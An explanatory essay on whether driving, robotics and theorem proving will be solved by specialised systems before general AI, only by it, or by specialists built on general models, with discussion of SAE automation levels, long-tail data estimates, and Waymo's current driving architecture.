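# Will narrow autonomous systems be solved before general AI, or only by it?

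## What would count as solving driving, robotics or theorem proving?

For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers built separate systems to drive cars, do housework and prove theorems. Developers now also train general models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, on text and images from every field, and people use the same model to write code, translate a letter or plan a holiday. Engineers might solve driving, robotics and theorem proving one at a time, while AI as a whole still falls well short of people. Or these problems might remain unsolved until there is general AI, meaning a model that can do almost everything a person can do, and then be solved at roughly the same time.

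There are three answers to whether narrow autonomous systems will be solved before general AI. The specialist-first answer is that engineering for each task is enough, without general AI. The general-only answer is that the last and hardest part of each task requires so much human knowledge that only general AI will be able to do it. The mixed answer is that specialised systems will solve these tasks, but only by building on general models that still fall short of general AI.

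Much of the disagreement turns on what "general" and "solved" mean.

### Narrow systems and general models

A narrow system is one that people build and deploy for one kind of task. AlphaGo is a very clear example. It learned Go from professional games and from playing itself, and it only plays Go. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates its generality at 1 on a scale from 0 to 5. The paper rates ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, at 3 because it could handle several unrelated kinds of task. A system rated 4 can handle most domains of human thought and one rated 5 can handle all of them, so general AI is at the top end of the scale.

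"Narrow" describes the job a system does, not how the system is built. Suppose a company takes a general model that already recognises boxes, tape and hands, trains it further on recordings of a robot arm, and installs the result on a packing line. The robot is a narrow system because it only packs boxes, yet much of what it learned about boxes came from pictures and text unrelated to packing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a related point about agents, that one underlying model can have a very different profile depending on the setting and the tools developers give it. The mixed answer needs its own place because "a narrow system" and "a general model" are both true descriptions of what did the packing.

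Levels of AGI, a framework that Google DeepMind presented in 2023 (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence), sorts systems by breadth into two categories, narrow and general. Narrow systems perform clearly scoped tasks, and the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives image generation and protein structure prediction as examples. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees. That seems right, and it makes the arrival of general AI hard to date. More important for robotics, the framework defines general systems as those that handle a wide range of *non-physical* tasks. A model could therefore count as general AI without having picked up a cup, and whether it could run a kitchen would remain an open question.

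### Solved within limits, solved without limits

People who disagree about whether driving is "solved" often agree on the facts but mean different things by the word. A task is solved within limits when a machine does it unattended, at least as reliably as a human, in specified places and conditions. It is solved without limits when a machine does it unattended wherever and whenever a competent person could.

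Of the three fields, driving has the best-developed vocabulary for defining what would count as solved. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by how driving is divided between the human and the system.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Where it works |
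|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes for a moment, as emergency braking does | Drives | Anywhere |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises | Stated conditions |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises | Stated conditions |
| 3 | Does all the driving | Takes over when the system asks | Stated conditions |
| 4 | Does all the driving and, if something goes wrong, brings the car to a safe stop | Rides as a passenger | Stated conditions |
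| 5 | The same as at Level 4 | Rides as a passenger | Wherever a typically skilled driver could drive |

The stated conditions are the system's operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds, hours and so on that its engineers designed it for. Level 5 is the only automated level without one. SAE still allows a Level 5 car to pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm or on a flooded road, since a human driver would have to do the same.

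Level 4 roughly corresponds to "solved within limits" and Level 5 to "solved without limits". But the levels describe the role the manufacturer designed the system for, not how well it performs, so counting driving as solved within limits also requires evidence about safety.

The level of automation alone doesn't show how capable a system is. SAE International notes that driverless airport shuttles on enclosed courses have been at Level 4 for many decades. A Level 3 system that works on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build than one of these shuttles. If the limits are tight enough, almost any task was solved long ago. It is therefore useful to ask how wide a system's limits are, and how much of the driving that people actually do falls inside them.

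A taxi in a mapped city is the current test case. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had extended its driverless service to 14 cities by early September 2026. Its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to state data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). This domain is far wider than an airport shuttle's but still bounded, whereas a person with a driving licence can drive in a new area without waiting for anyone to extend coverage to it. Waymo's coverage grows in measurable patches, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes one week of such growth in October.

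"Unattended" also needs a careful definition, because SAE allows for remote assistance, in which a distant person advises a car that cannot determine how to proceed. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and an assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to carry on. SAE still treats the car as doing all the driving because the assistant never steers or brakes. That rule is sensible for classifying systems, but how often cars request help matters when deciding whether a task is solved, since each request marks a situation that the car needed a person to resolve.

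Such situations belong to what engineers call the long tail, the many kinds of rare event that together happen often enough to matter. In *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, kraemahz (2022) lists some for driving, including sinkholes, debris from landslides, paint thrown over the sensors, and thieves who pose as road workers to get at the cargo. A commenter adds a custom from Karachi, where a driver waiting at a red light on an empty road will pull away if a motorcycle tries to stop alongside, for fear of a mugging. None of these is likely on a given trip, but a large fleet will keep meeting one or another of them. An operational design domain removes part of the tail, since a service that does not run in snow does not need to handle it, but it cannot remove everything, because a sinkhole can open in a mapped city too. The standard is a competent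 person rather than a perfect one, and another commenter doubts that people handle these situations especially well.

An industrial robot arm that welds the same joint on every car body has solved its task within limits, because it needs each part to arrive in the same position and a fence to keep people out. A test named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has no such limits. A robot must enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee, which means finding the mugs, working out how to use a machine it has never seen, and not scalding anyone. A robot that did this reliably in any ordinary kitchen would have solved coffee-making without limits. It would not have solved housework, of which coffee is a small part, and reports of a robot's success in one kitchen tend to blur that distinction.

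In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then an AI researcher at Google, grades systems by how far they can go beyond what they and their developers have met before. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known kind, such as telling cats from dogs in unseen photographs. Broad generalisation means handling situations across a whole field of activity, including ones the developers could not have foreseen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new kinds of task, and in 2019 Chollet knew of it only in living things. He gives both Level 5 driving and the coffee test, which involves making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, as examples of broad generalisation. On this view, solving either without limits requires much broader generalisation than a factory arm has, but less than general intelligence.

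Theorem proving fits the two senses of "solved" less neatly. The setters of a competition problem know that it has a fairly short solution using methods the contestants have learned. A machine that reliably solves such problems has solved theorem proving within those limits. An open conjecture may be false, or its proof may need ideas that nobody has had. By definition, no competent person has yet settled it, so it lies beyond the standard of "whatever a competent person could do". A machine might settle a famous conjecture and still fail at a routine step that a graduate student in another branch of mathematics would find easy. One such result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for "solved without limits", which requires proofs across the whole of mathematics.

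Reliability also means something different in theorem proving than in driving or robotics. If a mathematician states a theorem correctly in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, the prover can fail a thousand times before it finds a valid proof, and each failure uses up only computing time. A car or a kitchen robot has no such checker, and its failures can injure people.

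### AI-complete problems

Researchers call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would need general intelligence. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* traces the term to Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s. It is modelled on "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation for problems where a fast method for any one would yield a fast method for a huge class of problems. In 1991 the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gave the usual meaning, which is that solving the problem presupposes human-level machine intelligence and so is "just too hard". Its examples were seeing and understanding language as well as a human does. The main change in the later version at Cool Jargon of the Day's *AI-complete* is that it reports failed attempts up to 1996.

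Yampolskiy tries to turn the slang into mathematics. Imagine a "human oracle", a device that can do anything that any human mind can do. A problem is AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

- The oracle can solve it.
- An efficient procedure can convert every other problem that the oracle can solve into this one. ("Efficient" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.)

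The Turing test, in which a machine must converse like a person, qualifies because a questioner can include any problem in the conversation. The starting position on a chessboard holds too little information for chess to qualify.

The proof is neat, but it concerns what someone *could* write into a problem. In practice, a system may do very well on the questions people ask without being able to answer every conceivable one. Machine translation was on Yampolskiy's list of likely AI-complete problems, yet language models translated well years before any model could do most human work. Either translation was never AI-complete, or models can translate well without solving the AI-complete version of it. Defenders of the label can always say the second, which makes claims of AI-completeness hard to test.

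Chollet, by contrast, argues that we can't infer general ability from a machine's excellent chess as we can from a person's. A person has to learn the game with a mind made for other things, but developers can "buy" a machine as much skill at a task as they like, given unlimited training data or enough knowledge built in by hand. He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to learn new skills across a broad range. If he is right, developers could in principle handle driving's long tail of rare situations without general AI, even though some people suspect that driving is AI-complete. Anyone who claims that only general AI will solve a fixed task such as driving would then have to argue that general AI will arrive before developers have the resources to solve the task without it.

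### What would count for each answer

The best evidence for the specialist-first answer would be a system that meets the standard using only models trained for its task, at a time when the best general models still fail at much ordinary human work. A driving system would still count as such evidence if its company later added a general model to chat with passengers.

The view that only general AI will solve a task like driving would gain support if specialised systems long stayed within their limits despite money and data, and the task was then solved quickly, with little work specific to it, once models could do nearly everything else. A narrow system that could drive anywhere, in a world without general AI, would refute this view, but a taxi service in one city does not, because the view's defenders are talking about driving without limits.

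The natural way to test the mixed answer is to remove the general model, or train the same network from scratch on data from the task alone, and check whether the system still meets the standard. If it doesn't, and the general models of the day are still far from general AI, the mixed answer is right. Usually only the developer can run this test, so outsiders will often have to rely on the company's description of its system.

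A self-driving car is hard to classify if a general model wrote its software but the software contains no general model. Chollet separates a chess program from the intelligence of the people who wrote it, and in the same way the car's software is specialised even though the process that made it was general. The classification should depend on what the model could do when it wrote the software. If it could already do almost everything, the case supports the general-only answer, and otherwise it supports the mixed one. The answer may also differ between domains. Specialised systems could solve driving, for example, while housework requires general AI.

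The order matters for safety. If narrow systems come first, their failures happen in public while more general AI is still being developed. Some might serve as warning shots, which are limited failures that reveal a larger danger clearly and early enough for people to act. Engineers would also have years to learn how to test machines that work unattended, and some of what they learn might apply to general AI. If general AI comes first, or at the same time, there is less time for warnings or for this learning. If the mixed answer is right, a robot or car could inherit flaws from the general model inside it, and its accidents might reveal something about that model. Narrow systems can also be dangerous in their own right. Yampolskiy (2021) points out in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* that an AI need only surpass people in a few strategic domains to be dangerous.

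## When does a specialised system win, and when a general one?

Chess, Go and protein folding are the best evidence that engineers can master a hard task with a system that does nothing else. Specialised systems beat the best human players at chess and Go, and the best rival methods at protein folding, when general models were weak or did not exist. Driving and housework lack some of the conditions that made these successes possible.

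### Four specialist successes

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. A program of this sort tries each legal move, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on. It scores the positions at the end of these lines and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent also plays well. Deep Blue ran on 480 chips that did nothing but chess. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. The scores came from more than 8,000 features of a position, such as king safety and pawn structure. The team designed these by hand, in some cases to repair weaknesses that Kasparov had exposed when he beat an earlier version in 1996.

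Go was harder than chess because a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, against about 35 in chess, and nobody had managed to write a good formula for scoring a position. For AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues used neural networks instead (*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, 2016). They first trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. They then had it play against earlier copies of itself and adjusted it to favour the moves that won. They trained another network on these machine games to predict the winner from a position. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead as Deep Blue had done, but used one network to narrow the search to promising moves and the other to estimate who would win from the positions they led to. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in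 October 2015, which people in the field had thought was at least a decade away.

AlphaZero learned without the human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of chess and a network with random settings, then let it play itself 44 million times in nine hours on some 5,000 specialised processors (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, and the finished version lost none of their 100 games. The same algorithm also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but the developers trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained on chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

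AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It compares the sequence with those of related proteins, because two positions that have changed together during evolution often touch in the folded molecule. The network builds a table of how each pair of amino acids relates, adjusts it to make the distances between any three of them more consistent, and then places every amino acid in space. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports its results in a blind test on structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. Its median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. AlphaFold was trained on the structures of about 100,000 proteins, each of which had taken experimenters months or years to determine. Rothman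 (2023), in *Starting at Go*, rightly credits those decades of laboratory work as well as the network.

These systems had three things in common. Their targets were fixed, since the rules of chess do not change and a protein's experimentally measured structure is the same whoever predicts it. Developers could score them exactly, using either the result of the game or the distance between predicted and measured atoms. Developers also had plenty of data, because a computer can simulate a game perfectly and biologists had filled a public database with protein structures. The examples fit Chollet's point that developers can produce skill at a fixed task with enough data.

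Driving meets fewer of these conditions. A crash is a clear failure, but crashes are too rare to learn much from, and no formula measures how well a car handled an ordinary trip through a busy junction. A simulator is only as good as its model of other road users. Housework meets even fewer, since "tidy the kitchen" has no agreed score and few people have recorded themselves doing it in a form that a robot can learn from. Theorem proving is much closer to chess, because the rules of proof are fixed and a computer can check the result. If these conditions are what made specialised systems succeed, theorem proving should suit them better than housework does.

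### General methods and general models

The best-known argument for generality is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain. Researchers build in what they know because it helps right away, but as computation gets cheaper, methods that can use more of it, chiefly search and learning, overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later did better still with even less of that knowledge.

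Chess supports Sutton's argument less clearly than he suggests. He attributes Deep Blue's victory to its massive search, but Campbell and colleagues judged after the 1996 defeat that the search was already acceptable. They spent the vast majority of their time before the rematch on the hand-designed scoring of positions, and a grandmaster helped them find its faults. AlphaZero is a better example because it used no such hand-designed knowledge and beat a program full of it, though it came twenty years after Deep Blue.

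That delay matters for the order in which problems are solved. Sutton grants that human knowledge always helps in the short term, so the bitter lesson is compatible with hand-built systems solving a problem first and general methods replacing them later. Because the lesson is about the long run, it doesn't settle whether cars will drive themselves before general AI exists.

A general *method* is also different from a general *model*. AlphaZero's method was general enough to learn three games, but each trained network played only one. The bitter lesson therefore supports replacing hand-written driving rules with learning from huge amounts of driving data, but a company that did this would still have a narrow system. AlphaFold doesn't fit the lesson neatly, because its designers built physical and biological knowledge into the network. Perhaps a later system will do better without that knowledge,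 as Sutton would predict.

The bitter lesson supports general models only if training on everything beats training on the task alone. The usual reason for believing this is transfer, where learning from one kind of data improves a model's performance on another. A driving network trained from scratch must learn from driving recordings that a child may run after a ball, or that a mattress tied to a roof may come loose. General models can learn such things from text and pictures that were not collected to train cars. Transfer should help most where task data are scarce. It would have helped AlphaZero little, since AlphaZero could always play more games, but it could help a household robot a great deal. The contest between specialised provers and general models in the proof language Lean tests an intermediate case.

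When people say driving needs general AI, they usually have common sense in mind. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, gives a good example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A driver who sees a pedestrian resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign should stop and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the same sign on a loose pole, the driver should stay stopped until the worker turns it round. Any decent set of training data contains poles, people and stop signs, but the right action depends on how they are combined, and the number of possible combinations is enormous.

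Another of Koopman's stories suggests that a narrow system may not need to fully understand a scene to respond safely. He once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because something felt wrong. He worked out only afterwards that the dog was straining against a leash too thin to see, stretched across his path. A narrow system could do the same if it could reliably tell that a scene was unfamiliar, but Koopman warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in these cases. Its success may therefore depend on whether engineers can give it a reliable sense that something is odd without building the rest of human common sense.

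### The long tail in numbers

We can use a simple calculation to estimate how much data would be needed if data alone had to cover the rare cases. We sort the unusual events that cars encounter into infinitely many kinds, ranked from most common to rarest, and assume that the probability of kind *i* is proportional to 1/*i*². The second kind is then a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and so on.

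After a fleet has met *n* events, it has probably met most kinds with a probability above 1/*n* and few of the rarer ones. With 10,000 events, just under 80 kinds are that common. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is roughly the combined probability of all the rest, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*:

| Events met so far | Chance that the next event is of a new kind |
|---|---|
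| 100 | 6.9%, or about 1 in 14 |
| 10,000 | 0.69%, or about 1 in 145 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.069%, or about 1 in 1,450 |

Each tenfold cut in the chance of meeting a new kind takes a hundred times as much data. More generally, if the probability of kind *i* is proportional to *i*^(−*a*), with *a* greater than 1, that chance falls roughly as *n*^(−(1−1/*a*)). The formula comes from *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021), which uses it to study why neural networks' errors shrink the way they do as the data grow. A tenfold cut takes about 32 times as much data if *a* is 3, but a thousand times as much if *a* is 1.5 and a million times if *a* is 1.2.

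As a fleet grows, news reports of strange failures could become more frequent even while the risk per mile falls. Suppose a company expands its fleet a hundredfold and has also gathered a hundred times as much data. With *a* at 2, each event is a tenth as likely to be new, but the fleet meets a hundred times as many events a day, so it meets ten times as many new kinds of event a day as before.

This is an illustration rather than an estimate for real roads, because nobody knows the value of *a* for driving or whether a single power law fits. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finds power-law tails in the behaviour of both human-driven and automated vehicles. This makes a long tail plausible, but the paper measures variation in driving behaviour, not the number of kinds of event. A company also can't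 work out the remaining risk from its own records alone. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no method can learn the probability of unseen events to a given relative accuracy without some assumption about how the probabilities are distributed. An engineer who says that the fleet has now seen nearly everything is making such an assumption.

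The larger simplification is that Hutter's imaginary learner only memorises. It handles an event correctly if it has met that kind before and fails otherwise. Neither human drivers nor neural networks work this way. General knowledge would change the calculation.

General knowledge would let a car treat some different kinds of hazard as nearly the same. A system that memorises has to learn about sinkholes, missing manhole covers and collapsed bridges separately, while one that understands what a hole does to a car can handle them in much the same way. A model trained on text about landslides would also need no landslide in its driving data, and it could work out how to handle some other new hazards on the spot. If a general model handled nine out of ten new kinds correctly, failures would fall tenfold, which with *a* at 2 is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in driving data. But if the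 share stayed at nine in ten, the next tenfold cut would again require a hundred times as much data. General knowledge of this sort therefore lowers the curve of failures against driving data without making it steeper.

It could get steeper if rare events share rules that a model can discover. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses artificial data generated by hidden layers of rules. The error on this data stays high until the learner has enough examples to infer the rules, then drops quickly. It is an open question whether road events share rules in this way. A flooded road and a blocked road have a lot in common, but a thief posing as a road worker and paint thrown over a camera share almost nothing except that somebody means harm.

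The case that only general AI will solve narrow autonomy is strongest for rare driving situations. If these together make up a significant share of driving and have little in common, no company could afford to collect enough data to cover them, and a car will have to reason about situations it has never encountered. A specialised system can succeed first only if such situations are less common, the car has a narrower operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in), or it can reliably stop safely and ask for help.

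### Speed, cost, reliability and private data

A specialised network needs less computation. *Rethinking Foundation Model Collaboration* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared specialised networks with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, on four tasks that driving software performs: finding objects in a picture, locating them in three dimensions, predicting where vehicles will go, and marking which parts of an image are cars. Even after further training on each task, the vision-language model was less accurate on all four and used between 4.3 and 7.1 times as much computation. Its average error in predicting vehicles' paths was four times the specialist's.

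They then combined the two, with the specialist proposing several answers and the general model picking among them. This beat the specialist alone on every task and cost only 1.4 to 1.8 times as much. The error in predicted paths fell by 39%. Simple hand-written rules for choosing among the candidates achieved about two-thirds of that reduction, so not all of it was due to general knowledge. In three-dimensional detection, however, similar rules achieved less than a fifth of the improvement.

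The result only modestly favours the mixed answer. The general model was small, at seven billion parameters, and a bigger one might have done much better by itself, though it would have cost more to run. The tests used recorded scenes, so the system's choices had no effect on what happened next. A general model that picks from a list also cannot help when the right answer is missing from the list, which is likely in the long tail.

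Cost and delay matter more in a moving car than in an office. A general model that takes several seconds to respond is fine for proving a theorem but useless for avoiding a cyclist. Silver and colleagues faced a smaller trade-off between speed and accuracy when they built AlphaGo. They trained one network that took three milliseconds to suggest a move and a cruder one that took two microseconds, which they used to play positions out to the end. As computation gets cheaper, cost will become a weaker argument for specialised systems, but a car's battery and the reaction time it needs will still limit the size of the model it can run on board.

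A specialised system has advantages in reliability, but only within the limits its engineers planned for. It has a limited range of outputs, and engineers can test it repeatedly on its one job without a new version of the model changing its behaviour. A vision-language model can return an answer in the wrong format, and Lin and colleagues suggest falling back on the specialist's result whenever that happens. Specialisation does rather little to help solve a task without those limits. A specialist may fail badly just outside them, and even strong Go programs have lost to opponents who used strange tactics designed to confuse them.

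Private data may favour specialists too. A robotaxi company has recordings of its own near misses, which the developer of a general model can't find on the public web. But none of the four successes above depended on private data. AlphaGo learned from games on an online server, AlphaZero made its own data, and AlphaFold used a public database. A company with valuable recordings can also use them to train a general model further, so owning the data helps the company but doesn't determine what kind of model it should start from.

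### The argument that AI must specialise

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who include Yann LeCun, a founder of modern deep learning, make a more ambitious case for specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that human intelligence isn't general either, since people are good at what evolution needed and poor at, for example, chess, where a cheap computer beats the world's best player. In their view, the AI that folds our proteins should not fold our laundry. They want researchers to aim for systems that quickly learn to exceed people at any useful task, and to judge those systems by how fast they learn.

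One argument for specialised systems is the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It shows that any two optimisation methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method can do better than another on some problems only by doing worse on others. The theorem is true, but it is weak support for specialised systems, because nearly all the problems in that average are patternless ones that nobody will ever want solved. Driving, cooking and carrying boxes all take place in the same world, with the same gravity and the same people, so a method can be good at all of them even if it does badly on problems that never come up.

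Their argument from finite resources is better. A system that spreads its capacity over many tasks has less for each, so a specialist with the same budget should win. They point out that with infinitely many tasks, each would get almost nothing. But general AI, as most people use the term, would only have to cover the finite range of things that people do. The budgets also differ in practice. The developer of a general model can spread the cost of training over all its users, whereas the developer of a laundry robot has to recover that cost from laundry alone. The general model may therefore be so much larger that even a tenth of its capacity is worth more than a small specialised model.

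They also cite negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a model worse at another. This does happen, but they acknowledge that training on one task can also make a model better at another when the tasks share an underlying structure. Their example of proteins and laundry favours their argument because the two share almost no structure. A pair with more in common, such as laundry and washing-up, would have been a harder test.

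Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a specialist's success is AlphaFold. It solved its problem first, but no general model of the time was a serious competitor, so the example can't show that specialists beat general models. They add that a general model might match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending each query to a different part of the network. That is reasonable as engineering, but it makes their thesis hard to refute. If a single model drove, cooked and proved theorems, they could say that it contained three specialists, but it would still be one general model for the question of whether narrow systems or general AI will come first.

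Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little time, memory or data. They seem right, but this doesn't settle much about whether cars need specialised systems. People drive well enough with minds that evolved for other things, so a generalist can evidently do the job.

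The main gap in the argument is that it concerns which system will be *best* at a task, while solving driving only requires being as reliable as a competent human. Even if a specialist will always drive a little better than a general model, specialists could solve driving a decade before general AI arrives, or they could stall on rare situations and leave it unsolved until then.

Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton on the bitter lesson. They write that builders of a protein-folding system will need to know less and less about proteins, but that the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. This useful distinction fits AlphaZero exactly. Their proposal challenges general models less than the slogan suggests, because they say a system must first learn generic knowledge from unlabelled data and build a model of how the world works if it is to adapt quickly. A specialist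 that starts from generic knowledge is close to what the mixed answer describes.

### General AI as the engineer

General AI could also solve a narrow task by building a specialised system for it. A general model could write a driving simulator, generate millions of scenes, write the code that scores each attempt, and train a small network on the results. It could then read the failure logs, add similar scenes, and train the network again. The car would carry only the small network, so the objections about cost and reaction time would not apply. Project Fetch, in which Anthropic's staff programmed a robot dog with and without help from its model Claude, was an early look at part of this approach.

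Specialised systems have always taken a lot of skilled labour to build. Campbell and colleagues report that the chip for the first Deep Blue took three years to design. Silver and colleagues wrote that conventional chess programs "cannot be generalised to other problems without significant human effort". If a machine can supply that effort, the need for it is no longer much of an objection, and even the bitter lesson would be weaker in one respect. Hand-built knowledge lost out because the supply of expert hours grows slowly while computation gets cheaper. A general model turns computation into something like expert hours, so detailed, purpose-built designs might become competitive again.

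Some parts of the work would not speed up as much. However fast its programmers worked, AlphaFold needed the 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined one by one. Robots have to handle real objects and cars have to drive real miles before anyone should trust them. Suppose a project needs four years of engineering and two years of road testing. An automated engineer that works ten times as fast would cut the total from six years to 2.4, and after that only faster testing would help much. Koopman also doubts that retraining always fixes a fault that engineers have found.

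The long tail would limit this route too, but less than it limits data collection. A simulator contains only what its author thought to include. A human team might forget the hand-held stop sign, but a model trained on millions of accounts of odd things on roads could list many such cases and simulate them all. General knowledge would then reach the car through its training, even if the network on board was never trained on text. The model would still have to turn each written case into a realistic scene, and a wrong simulation can teach the car the wrong response.

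A model might become good enough at software engineering and machine learning to build specialised systems while still being unable to do much of the other work people do. Narrow systems would then come first, as the mixed answer predicts. But they could arrive in quick succession and only shortly before general AI, because a model that can build a driving system in months could also help build its successor.

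## How were driverless cars built, and what did general models add?

The first driverless taxis were built without general models. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020, three years before Google released Gemini. It has since replaced most of its software with a few large neural networks, one of which it trained using Gemini. Tesla and the British company Wayve use a single network for the whole driving task. A large network that has learned only from driving is still a narrow system, so how much general models contributed depends on what each company's networks learned from.

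### From separate modules to a few large networks

Vanhoucke, in *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, lists four questions for a self-driving car: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? Engineers at first wrote separate software for each. One module compared sensor readings with a stored map to find the car's position. A perception module picked out nearby vehicles, people and signals, a prediction module estimated where each would go, and a planning module chose a path. Some of these modules contained several narrower models. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a post from August 2026, describes how the early industry used one model to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to tell when a light turned green.

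Modules are easy to debug. If the car brakes for no reason, an engineer can check whether perception reported something that wasn't there or planning overreacted to a real object. The modules' weakness is that they pass each other only the information that engineers chose in advance. If perception reports only each pedestrian's position and speed, for example, the planner can't take into account that a pedestrian is looking down at a phone. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *EMMA* that experts design these interfaces for particular situations, so the interfaces may work badly in new ones.

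The alternative is an end-to-end system, a single network that turns sensor input directly into driving actions. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN did this with a small network in 1988, and engineers at Nvidia tried it again with a much deeper one in 2016. For a long time, though, developers mostly added learning to commercial cars one module at a time, then merged the modules into fewer, larger ones.

MotionLM, a Waymo model from 2023, shows how these larger modules used methods from language models. It treats the path of each car or pedestrian as a sentence whose words are small movements, and it predicts the next movement much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Vanhoucke reports that models of this kind improved with more parameters, more data and more computation while running, as language models do. Although its method was general, MotionLM learned from driving data, not text, so it had none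 of a chatbot's knowledge and was as specialized as AlphaZero.

Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end network around 2023. Wayve had planned to use one since its founding in 2017. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Waymo's engineers now train their system end to end too, although it still has distinct parts. Many people had assumed that Waymo still relied on hand-written rules until the company described its commercial system in December 2025.

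### Waymo's current system

Waymo's December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, gives the fullest account. In the system it describes, two networks process data about the road, and a third determines how the car responds.

The sensor fusion encoder, which does the fast work, combines images from cameras, distances from lidar (which bounces laser light off objects) and speeds from radar. Matching the laser measurements to the camera's pixels lets it place each object precisely in space. Its output includes labelled objects of the old kind, such as a cyclist at a certain position, and embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that describe the scene. Training rather than a programmer determines what the numbers stand for, so they can carry details that nobody thought to name. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that good driving depends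 on too many variables for anyone to list.

The second network is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini and then trained further on driving data and tasks. It uses only camera images to interpret the scene. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on the road ahead. A system that checks only for free space could drive past if the lanes beside the vehicle are clear, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

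Both networks feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do, draws a detailed map of the surroundings and proposes a path for the car. During training, engineers compare the decoder's outputs with what happened in recorded driving, and the corrections pass back through the decoder into both networks. The sensor fusion encoder therefore learns to pass on information that improves the decoder's outputs. Drago Anguelov of Waymo has argued that "end-to-end" properly describes this way of training rather than the system's structure, since engineers can train several modules together.

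Before a Waymo car follows a path, a separate layer of software checks the path against the limits of physics and the traffic laws, and can block it if it risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer independent but also describes it as AI-based and partly inspired by generative models, so some of its mistakes might resemble those of the system it checks.

The networks that Waymo trains first are too big for a car. Engineers use these large "teacher" models to train smaller "student" models to give the same outputs, a technique called distillation. The student is usually better than a model of the same size that learned from the raw data alone. Even the student needs a powerful computer, and ケータイ Watch's *Waymo、独自設計5nm ASIC搭載の自動運転向け車載コンピューティングシステムを公開* (2026) reports that the one in Waymo's cars performs more than 1,000 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 2 Super has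 34 billion parameters, and the version for cars has about two billion, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). Like Waymo, Nvidia combines old and new methods. Its conventional system and its reasoning model each propose a path, and another layer picks one.

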